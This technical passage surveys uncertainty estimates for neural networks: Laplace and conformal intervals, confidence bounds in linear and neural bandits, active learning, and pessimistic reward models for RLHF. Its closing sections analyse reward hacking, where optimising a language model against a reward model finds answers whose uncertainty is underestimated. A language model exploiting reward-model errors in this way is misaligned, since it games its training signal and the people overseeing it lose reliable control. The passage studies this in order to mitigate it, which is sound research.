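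The theory also predicts that the posterior can jump between regions of parameter space. Up to smaller terms, it concentrates in the region with the lowest value of $nL+\kappa\ln n$, where $L$ is the region's best expected loss. Suppose one region has an excess loss of 0.01 and $\kappa=5$, and another has no excess loss and $\kappa=20$. The posterior concentrates in the simpler, less accurate region up to about 14,400 examples, then moves to the other. A Gaussian around the first solution does not indicate that this move is coming. Murfet describes distinct stages in the training of language models with about three million parameters, but he is not certain that the prediction matters for very large ones. Training by gradient descent also differs from updating a posterior.

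In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty changes with the number of training examples $N$ for several methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is zero when all the networks or random draws agree.

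In a test of the linearised Laplace approximation, a small network was trained on 5 to 500 points from a two-class toy problem. For every prior tried, the variance of the logit approached a $1/N$ decline, so the width shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The formula implies this rate because each example adds to the curvature. Agreement with $1/N$ gives no information about the network's errors, as the $\theta^2$ example shows.

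The other methods gave less regular results. On image classifiers, the average uncertainty usually fell roughly as a power of $N$, but the exponent varied with the architecture, dropout rate and training schedule. Many of these fits use only four training-set sizes, from a quarter of the data to all of it, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law. With an optimiser that seeks flat minima, the uncertainty rose as data were added. For a pretrained language model, it stayed roughly constant as fine-tuning data were added, possibly because the fine-tuning set was so small compared with the pretraining data.

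Rosso and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty typically remains non-negligible even with large data sets. They have no theory that predicts the exponents, so extrapolating a width to more data requires measurements on the same network and training method.

### Bias and conformal correction

Even the exact variance of a prediction at a point leaves out its bias. A common remedy is to recalibrate by multiplying all the widths by a constant, chosen so that, say, 95% of the intervals contain the labels of held-out examples. This corrects the average coverage, but it adds the most length where the norm-based width is already largest, whether or not the bias is large there. The constant also has to grow as data accumulate, because the norm-based width shrinks while a fixed bias does not.

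Conformal prediction is a form of recalibration that guarantees how often the intervals contain the true label. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, trains the network on part of the data and computes the absolute errors on the rest. With 99 held-out examples and a 95% target, the interval extends from the prediction by the 95th smallest error in each direction. If a new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the interval contains the new label with probability at least 95%, even if the model is badly wrong.

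The interval has the same length everywhere, however. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, use the norm to vary it. Let

$$\hat h(x)=\frac1n\,g(x)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x),$$

which is the network's version of leverage. Their method SCP-GN divides each held-out error by $\sqrt{1+\hat h(x_i)}$, finds the required quantile $q$, and reports $f(x)\pm q\sqrt{1+\hat h(x)}$. The guarantee still holds because $\hat h$ comes only from the training part.

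Full conformal prediction avoids holding out data. It adds the test input to the training set with a candidate label $y$, retrains, and keeps $y$ in the interval if the test error is not unusually large compared with the training errors. Doing this exactly would mean retraining for every candidate. ACP-GN, the main proposal of Tailor and colleagues, estimates the result of retraining from a single Newton step that uses $G$. After the step, the test error is approximately

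$$\frac{y-f(x)}{1+\hat h(x)} .$$

If $\hat h(x)=9$, for example, retraining on a candidate label 10 units from the prediction leaves an error of only 1. The network can easily fit that label, so there is little reason to exclude it, and the interval is long. The calculation is exact for the linearised network at its own optimum.

Tailor and colleagues tested the methods on standard regression data. The table gives the percentage of test labels inside the intervals for 90% and 99% targets:

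| Data set | Examples | Linearised Laplace | ACP-GN | SCP-GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 88.7 / 93.9 | 87.4 / 99.0 | 89.9 / 99.2 |
| Bike | 10,886 | 89.8 / 96.8 | 89.4 / 98.7 | 90.3 / 99.0 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 85.4 / 94.8 | 87.5 / 98.2 | 89.8 / 98.9 |
| Facebook 2 | 81,311 | 97.5 / 98.7 | 90.5 / 99.4 | 90.0 / 99.0 |

The Laplace intervals do worst at the 99% level on three of the four data sets, mainly because the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. On the yacht data, ACP-GN's 99% intervals are 4.3 times as long as its 90% intervals, whereas the ratio under a Gaussian formula is always 1.57. ACP-GN has no coverage guarantee, because it only approximates the retraining, and it slightly misses its target coverage on the larger data sets, though a variant that splits the data does have a guarantee.

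SCP-GN and plain split conformal prediction use the same split, so comparing them shows how much the norm contributes. Across the six data sets in the paper's main results, the norm shortened the average interval by 1% to 11% at the 90% level and by 4% to 32% at the 99% level. The norm therefore carries information about where the errors are large, but at the 90% level the overall size of the errors determines most of the interval's length.

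These intervals are meant to cover noisy labels, so they are not confidence widths for the true function and don't shrink to zero as data accumulate. Their coverage guarantee is also an average over inputs like the training data. If 95% of inputs are of a common type and 5% are of a rare type, a method can meet a 95% target by covering every label of the common type and none of the rare type.

Calibration doesn't guarantee coverage for inputs from a different source, such as evening runway images when the calibration images were taken in the morning. The factor $\sqrt{1+\hat h(x)}$ may lengthen the intervals for the evening images, but for a gradient outside the span of the training gradients, the amount depends on the damping, and the morning images can't be used to check that choice.

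## Using the width to choose data and actions

A confidence width can help someone choose what to measure next, by finding inputs where the width is large, or which prediction to rely on, by finding inputs where it is small. Inputs chosen this way are not typical, so intervals with 95% coverage on average may fail much more often on them.

### When earlier labels choose later inputs

The variance formula from linear regression no longer holds when earlier labels influence later inputs, because the inputs then depend on the noise. Suppose someone repeatedly measures an input whose true value is zero and moves on as soon as the 95% interval excludes zero. Each interval would be valid if the number of measurements were fixed in advance, but with up to 100 measurements, about 37% of such experiments produce an interval that excludes zero. The finite-sample theorem of Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori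 doesn't cover this case because it assumes fixed inputs.

Most of the theory concerns bandit problems. In each round, a learner chooses one of several actions, each described by an input $x$, and observes a noisy reward for that action alone. The regret is the total true reward lost by not always choosing the best action. In a linear bandit, the true reward is $x^\top\theta^\star$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, point out that several earlier papers contained errors from overlooking the dependence between actions and past noise.

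Their solution starts from the matrix

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^t x_sx_s^\top .$$

It is a sum over examples, so $\lambda$ here is $t$ times the damping used with averages, and $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ already includes the factor $1/\sqrt t$. The noise enters the ridge estimate through the vector $S_t=\sum_s\varepsilon_sx_s$. To bound it, take noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation 1, and consider for any fixed vector $u$ the quantity

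$$\exp\Bigl(u^\top S_t-\tfrac12\sum_{s=1}^t(u^\top x_s)^2\Bigr).$$

Its expected value never exceeds 1. When the noise of round $t$ arrives, the learner has already chosen $x_t$, so it doesn't matter how the learner used the past to choose it. Averaging over vectors $u$ drawn from a Gaussian with covariance $I/\lambda$ keeps the expected value at or below 1 and turns the expression into

$$\sqrt{\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det V_t}}\;\exp\Bigl(\tfrac12\|S_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\Bigr).$$

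By Markov's inequality, this exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Applying the same argument at the first round where the bound fails extends it to all rounds simultaneously. The bound is called self-normalised because the matrix used to measure $S_t$ is built from the same chosen inputs as $S_t$.

For noise of scale $\sigma$ and true weights of length at most $B$, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every input $x$ and every round $t$,

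$$|x^\top\hat\theta_t-x^\top\theta^\star|\le\beta_t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}},\qquad \beta_t=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac{\det V_t}{\det(\lambda I)}}+\sqrt\lambda\,B .$$

Equivalently, $\theta^\star$ lies in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta_t$. The term $\sqrt\lambda\,B$ accounts for the bias of ridge regression, so the interval is for the true value itself if the linear model is correct and $B$ is large enough.

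The norm is the same as with fixed inputs, but the multiplier is larger. The table gives the noise part of the multiplier at the 95% level for $\sigma=\lambda=1$ and inputs of length at most one, using the largest possible determinant. For comparison, the multiplier for a single prediction with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise is 1.96.

| Dimension $d$ | Rounds | All inputs at once, fixed design, no damping | All inputs and rounds, chosen inputs |
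|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11.2 | 21.6 |

So part of the increase is needed to cover every input simultaneously, and the rest is needed to cover every round and allow the learner to adapt.

### The price of adapting

Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, shows that a better proof could not in general remove the determinant from the multiplier, at least when measurements arrive continuously in time. In his construction, each input has $d$ coordinates fixed in advance and one extra coordinate that depends on earlier labels. Either all the true weights are 0, or the weight on the extra coordinate is 1 and the others are random.

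The design sets the extra coordinate so that, given the current estimates of the other weights, the predicted next label is the same whether the extra coordinate's weight is 0 or 1. The statistician therefore never learns which it is, and the best estimate remains one half, even though the norm shrinks as the inputs accumulate.

With $d=10$, $\lambda=1$ and a time span of 1,000, Lattimore's formula gives a mean squared error 9.3 times what the squared norm would imply if the inputs were fixed, so a typical error is about three times the norm. The result also contradicts a tighter bound that Lattimore and Szepesvári published in 2017, whose proof contained a mistake.

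Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) extend the conclusion to separate rounds in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*. Their result uses the information gain $\Gamma_n$, the largest value of $\ln(\det V_n/\det(\lambda I))$ over all choices of $n$ inputs. It is of order $d\ln n$ for a linear model but can grow like a power of $n$ for kernel regression, which has infinitely many features. For one specially built kernel on a two-dimensional domain, they prove that the multiplier must grow as $\sqrt{\Gamma_n}$. In one version of that kernel, $\Gamma_n$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so the multiplier grows like $n^{1/4}$, whereas with fixed inputs it typically grows only logarithmically. The proof does not settle the question for the commonly used Matérn kernels.

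### Why the widths must shrink

Choosing uncertain inputs can work because each measurement reduces the uncertainty at its own input, from a squared norm of $w^2$ to $w^2/(1+w^2)$. In the height and arm-span example, the input $(1,-1)$ has a squared norm of 20 in terms of $\Sigma$, or 0.20 in terms of $V$ with 100 observations. Five more measurements there would halve it to 0.10, whereas five more at $(1,1)$ would reduce the squared norm at $(1,1)$ by only about 5%.

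The elliptical potential argument turns this into a limit on how often a learner can encounter large widths. Adding one input changes the determinant by a known factor:

$$\det V_t=\det V_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}\bigr).$$

Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\ln\bigl(1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}\bigr)=\ln\frac{\det V_n}{\det(\lambda I)}\le d\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{nL^2}{d\lambda}\Bigr),$$

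where $L$ is the length of the longest input. The left side adds up the surprises, while the right side grows only logarithmically with $n$. With $d=10$, $L=\lambda=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the total is at most 46. An input with a squared norm above 0.5 contributes more than 0.405, so at most 113 of the 1,000 chosen inputs can have one. This holds for any way of choosing the inputs.

OFUL, the algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, chooses the action whose interval has the highest upper end, $x^\top\hat\theta+\beta\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$. If the intervals are valid, this upper end is at least as high as the best action's true reward, so the loss in that round is at most the length of the chosen action's interval, $2\beta\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$. The potential argument limits how often this interval can be wide, and the total regret therefore grows as $d\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

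The guarantee is loose for moderate $n$. With $d=10$, noise of scale 1 and rewards between $-1$ and 1, this argument shows only that the average loss after 100,000 rounds is at most 0.80, out of a possible 2. In a two-dimensional simulation, though, OFUL had much lower regret than an earlier algorithm with larger confidence sets. A variant that updates its estimate only when $\det V_t$ has grown by a fixed factor had similar regret with about 1/350 of the computation.

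### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, replace the inputs by parameter gradients. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, starts with random weights $\theta_0$ and the matrix $Z_0=\lambda I$. For a network whose hidden layers have $m$ units each, round $t$ goes as follows:

1. For every available action, compute the prediction $f(x;\theta_{t-1})$ and the gradient $g(x;\theta_{t-1})$.
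2. Add the bonus $\beta_{t-1}\sqrt{g^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}g/m}$ to each prediction, choose the action with the highest total, and observe its reward.
3. Add $gg^\top/m$ for the chosen action to $Z_{t-1}$ to get $Z_t$.
4. Starting again from $\theta_0$, train the network on all rewards so far, with a penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$.

The matrix update uses the gradient computed when each choice was made and never recomputes it. The determinant identity therefore holds exactly, and the potential argument applies to the stored gradients. But the stored gradients may no longer match those of the current network.

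In the two-parameter network from earlier, the gradient at $x=1$ is $(3,2)$ when $\theta=(2,3)$. Suppose that after one observation there, with $\lambda=m=1$, retraining moves the network to the equivalent setting $(1,6)$, where the gradient is $(6,1)$. The squared norm with the stored matrix is 8.4, so the algorithm treats $x=1$ as unfamiliar even though it has already observed that input. Recomputing the matrix with the new gradient would reduce the squared norm to 0.97. Doing this every round would keep the norm up to date, but the identity used in the potential argument would no longer hold.

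The proof avoids this conflict by making the network so wide that its gradients barely change. It first shows that at all the inputs the learner will meet, some parameter vector $\theta^\star$ close to $\theta_0$ satisfies

$$h(x)=g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^\star-\theta_0),$$

where $h(x)$ is the true reward. This step requires the neural tangent kernel matrix for those inputs to be invertible. The proof then shows that training moves the parameters by at most about $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$, which is small for large $m$. The network stays close to a linear model with the initial gradients as features, so the self-normalised bound applies, apart from error terms that shrink as the network widens.

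One of the conditions requires the network width $m$ to grow as $T^7L^{21}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $L$ is now the number of layers. For 10,000 rounds and two layers, that is about $2\times10^{34}$ units, ignoring a constant and the factors that involve logarithms and $\lambda$. Zhou and colleagues used 20 units in their 10,000-round experiment, and they remark that the requirement is probably not tight.

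The NeuralUCB experiments replaced the theoretical multiplier with a constant, using the best value from a grid for each task. On real data with networks of 100 units, they also kept only the diagonal of $Z_t$. NeuralUCB had much lower regret than linear methods on non-linear rewards, and it outperformed the same network with occasional random actions in place of the bonus. These results support using the norm to rank actions by uncertainty, but they don't test whether the bonus is a valid confidence width.

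NeuralUCB also outperformed a version that keeps the features fixed at their initial values, even though that version has a comparable regret bound and fits the theory better. The experiments suggest that learning features is useful, but the proof relies on the features barely changing.

### Later analyses and last-layer exploration

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) explores by random sampling instead of adding a bonus, and has a regret bound of the same order, $\tilde d\sqrt T$. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ is the log determinant of the kernel matrix divided by a logarithm of $T$. The bound has the same form as the linear result, except that $\tilde d$ can grow with $T$.

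*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains that for ReLU networks with $d$-dimensional inputs, the best known bound on the information gain over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(d-1)/d}$, so the regret bound grows as $T^{(d-1)/d+1/2}$. With 20-dimensional inputs, the regret bound grows as $T^{1.45}$, which guarantees nothing because regret can't grow faster than $T$ when rewards are bounded.

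Kassraie and Krause (2022) fixed this with SupNeuralUCB, whose regret grows as $\sqrt{\Gamma_T\,T}$. Algorithms of this type sort the rounds into groups so that the inputs chosen within a group don't depend on that group's noise, which makes the smaller fixed-input multiplier valid. In 20 dimensions, the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound falls from 1.45 to 0.975, so the average loss per round goes to zero, but halving its bound takes $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as many rounds. Lattimore adds that such modifications generally make linear bandit algorithms perform worse in practice.

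Hu and Simchi-Levi cite a 2026 paper by Takeno and colleagues that separates the noise in another way, using data thinning in kernel bandits. If a label $Y$ has Gaussian noise of known variance, one can draw a fresh noise value $W$ with the same variance and compute $Y+W$ and $Y-W$. Their errors are independent, so one copy can guide the choice of inputs and the other can supply the intervals. Each copy has twice the noise variance of the original label. The method achieves nearly optimal regret for a fixed kernel, but a network that learns its features from the labels would still need a separate argument.

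Many practical systems apply the linear method only to the last layer. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) trains the whole network but computes the bonus from the last hidden layer's activations, so the matrix has one row per activation instead of one per parameter. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that even this smaller matrix is often too large to invert in production.

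A bonus computed from only the last layer also gives the learner no incentive to try inputs that would test the weights in earlier layers. In the network with weights $w$, $v_1$ and $v_2$, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ had the same activation, although $v_2$ was untested. The last-layer bonus therefore falls at both inputs whenever the learner measures $(1,0)$. If the reward at $(1,1)$ is much higher than the network predicts, the learner may never measure it there.

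### Choosing examples to label

Active learning uses widths to choose which examples to label when the aim is an accurate model instead of a high reward. David MacKay, in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), measured the value of a label by how much it reduces uncertainty about the parameters. Under the Gaussian approximation, a label at $x$ is expected to provide

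$$\tfrac12\ln\bigl(1+\|g(x)\|^2_{V^{-1}}\bigr)$$

units of information, where $V$ is now the damped sum of the outer products of the gradients. This is half of one term in the elliptical potential sum, so the most informative input is the one with the largest width.

The most informative input may be irrelevant to the predictions someone cares about, so MacKay also considered the reduction in variance at chosen target inputs. For a target $u$, a label at $x$ reduces the squared norm by

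$$\frac{\bigl(g(u)^\top V^{-1}g(x)\bigr)^2}{1+\|g(x)\|^2_{V^{-1}}} .$$

In the height and arm-span example, $(1,-1)$ has a much larger width than $(1,1)$. But if the target is $(1,1)$, a label at $(1,-1)$ does not reduce the target's variance, because the data determine the sum and the difference of the coordinates separately.

Choosing a whole batch by width tends to select near-duplicates, since all copies of an uncertain example look equally useful until one of them has a label. BAIT, which Ash and colleagues introduced in *Gone Fishing* (2021), scores the batch as a whole. It seeks the set $S$ that minimises

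$$\operatorname{Tr}\Bigl[\Bigl(V+\sum_{x\in S}F_x\Bigr)^{-1}F_{\text{pool}}\Bigr],$$

where $V$ is the damped Fisher information of the examples labelled so far, $F_x$ is the Fisher information of one candidate, and $F_{\text{pool}}$ is the average over the pool. For regression with constant noise, this is proportional to the average squared norm over the pool after labelling the batch. BAIT builds the batch greedily and uses the last layer to keep the matrices small.

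None of these criteria detects bias. For the straight line fitted to $x^2$, labels at the two ends of the range reduce the variance most efficiently, but they cannot show that the function curves between them.

The same approach can reduce the number of comparisons people must make when training a language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the final layer of a reward model and uses the uncertainty to select pairs of answers for people to compare. That layer has about 512 parameters, so the full matrix takes only about a megabyte.

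### Subtracting the width from a reward

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually fit it to comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model is only an estimate, some answers get high scores by mistake. A pessimistic score subtracts a multiple of the width from the reward model's score, which gives the lower end of the confidence interval.

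Suppose the score is $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector of last-layer activations for a prompt and an answer. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer the first of two answers is the S-shaped function of the difference between the scores. Each comparison $i$ provides information only about the difference between the answers' activations, $u_i$. The Laplace approximation gives $w$ the inverse covariance

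$$H_w=\lambda I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_iu_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the observed choice. An answer is uncertain if its activations differ from those of the alternatives in directions that the comparisons hardly covered.

Computing the width of a difference is therefore better than computing the width of a single score. Suppose one activation is always 1. It cancels in every comparison, so the data never determine its weight, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it adds 100 to every answer's squared norm. If two answers' squared norms would be 1 and 20 without this term, adding it shrinks the gap between their norms from 3.5 to 0.9, although the constant has no effect on which answer is better. Measuring both answers relative to a reference answer removes the constant.

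Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse pessimism for rewards that are linear in known features. They build an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights and choose the policy (the rule for producing answers) with the highest worst-case expected reward over the ellipsoid. They prove that in some problems, maximising the estimated reward directly can keep failing when the pessimistic policy succeeds.

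For a single choice, the reason takes one line. If all the intervals are valid and $\hat a$ has the highest lower end, then for any other answer $a$,

$$r(\hat a)\ge\text{lower}(\hat a)\ge\text{lower}(a)\ge r(a)-2\,\text{width}(a),$$

where $r$ is the true reward. The loss depends on the width at the good answer $a$, whereas in OFUL it depended on the width at the chosen action. The comparison data therefore need to cover good answers well, but they need not cover every bad one.

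For language models, the simplest use is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ranks the answers by

$$\hat r(x,y)-\kappa\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\alpha$ is an uncertainty estimate and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Laplace-LoRA can supply such an estimate. It applies the Laplace approximation to the small trainable matrices that a common fine-tuning method adds to a frozen language model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 that used it to reduce the harm from over-optimising the reward in best-of-$N$ sampling.

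When training changes the language model itself, the sign of an answer's advantage is especially important. The advantage $A$ is the score minus the average score for the same prompt, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. SignCert-PO, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), computes how far $w$ would have to move to flip the sign:

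$$\frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the activations. This formula treats all directions of $w$ as equally uncertain. The paper compares it with a Laplace version, under which the probability of a flip is $\Phi(-|A|/\|h-\bar h\|_{H_w^{-1}})$.

SignCert-PO and the Laplace version can give very different results. For example, SignCert-PO gives the same distance, 0.35, for two answers that each have an advantage of 0.5 and whose values of $h-\bar h$ are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If $H_w$ is $100\,\Sigma$, with $\Sigma$ from the height and arm-span example, the Laplace version gives a probability of a wrong sign below one in a million for $(1,1)$ and of 13% for $(1,-1)$.

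Ensembles of reward models are the main alternative. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble and can be so cautious that performance suffers. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. Because variance is in squared units, doubling all the scores quadruples that penalty, so the multiple needs retuning for each reward model. A penalty proportional to the width would only double, so it wouldn't need retuning for this reason.

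### Searching for errors in the width

When we select the highest-scoring of many answers, the multiplier on the standard error matters even if every reported standard error is correct. Suppose a familiar answer has a true reward of 1 and a standard error of 0.1, and 1,000 unfamiliar answers have a true reward of 0 and independent errors with standard deviation 1. The highest score among the unfamiliar answers averages 3.2, so ranking by score alone almost always selects a bad answer. Subtracting two standard errors leaves about 1.2 for the best-scoring unfamiliar answer and 0.8 for the familiar one, so we usually still select a bad answer. Subtracting four nearly always selects the familiar answer. The multiplier must grow with the number of answers searched, as it did for intervals that cover many inputs at once.

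A larger multiplier doesn't help much when the standard error is wrong. Suppose the reported standard error is correct for 9,900 of 10,000 unfamiliar answers and ten times too small for the other 100. Subtracting four reported standard errors gives a highest score of about $-0.2$ among the 9,900 and about 2.1 among the 100. The familiar answer scores 0.6, so the search selects one of the 100 almost every time.

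A coverage test would barely detect the problem. Intervals of four reported standard errors on either side contain the true reward for 99.3% of these 10,000 answers, but they nearly always miss it for the answer that the search selects. High coverage on randomly sampled answers is therefore weak evidence that a penalty will remain effective under optimisation.

The norm has many known failures that a search could exploit. If feature collapse gives a bad answer the same activations as good ones, a last-layer penalty treats them alike. The sandwich norm would be a particularly bad penalty because it can be zero outside the span of the training gradients. The inverse-curvature norm is large there, but only for features that the reward model has formed.

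Many training methods also penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained language model and the original. This penalty limits the search without relying on the width, but the limit can be weak. A divergence of 5 (in natural-log units) can raise the probability of a particular kind of mistake from one in a million to about 41%.

When a bandit algorithm chooses an action because of an error in the width, it observes a new reward, which can correct the estimate. A pessimistic reward model gets no such correction if its comparison data stay fixed. Collecting human comparisons on the answers that the optimised model produces would provide new data to correct it. These data would depend on the noise in earlier comparisons, so intervals computed from them would need the larger multipliers for inputs chosen using earlier data.
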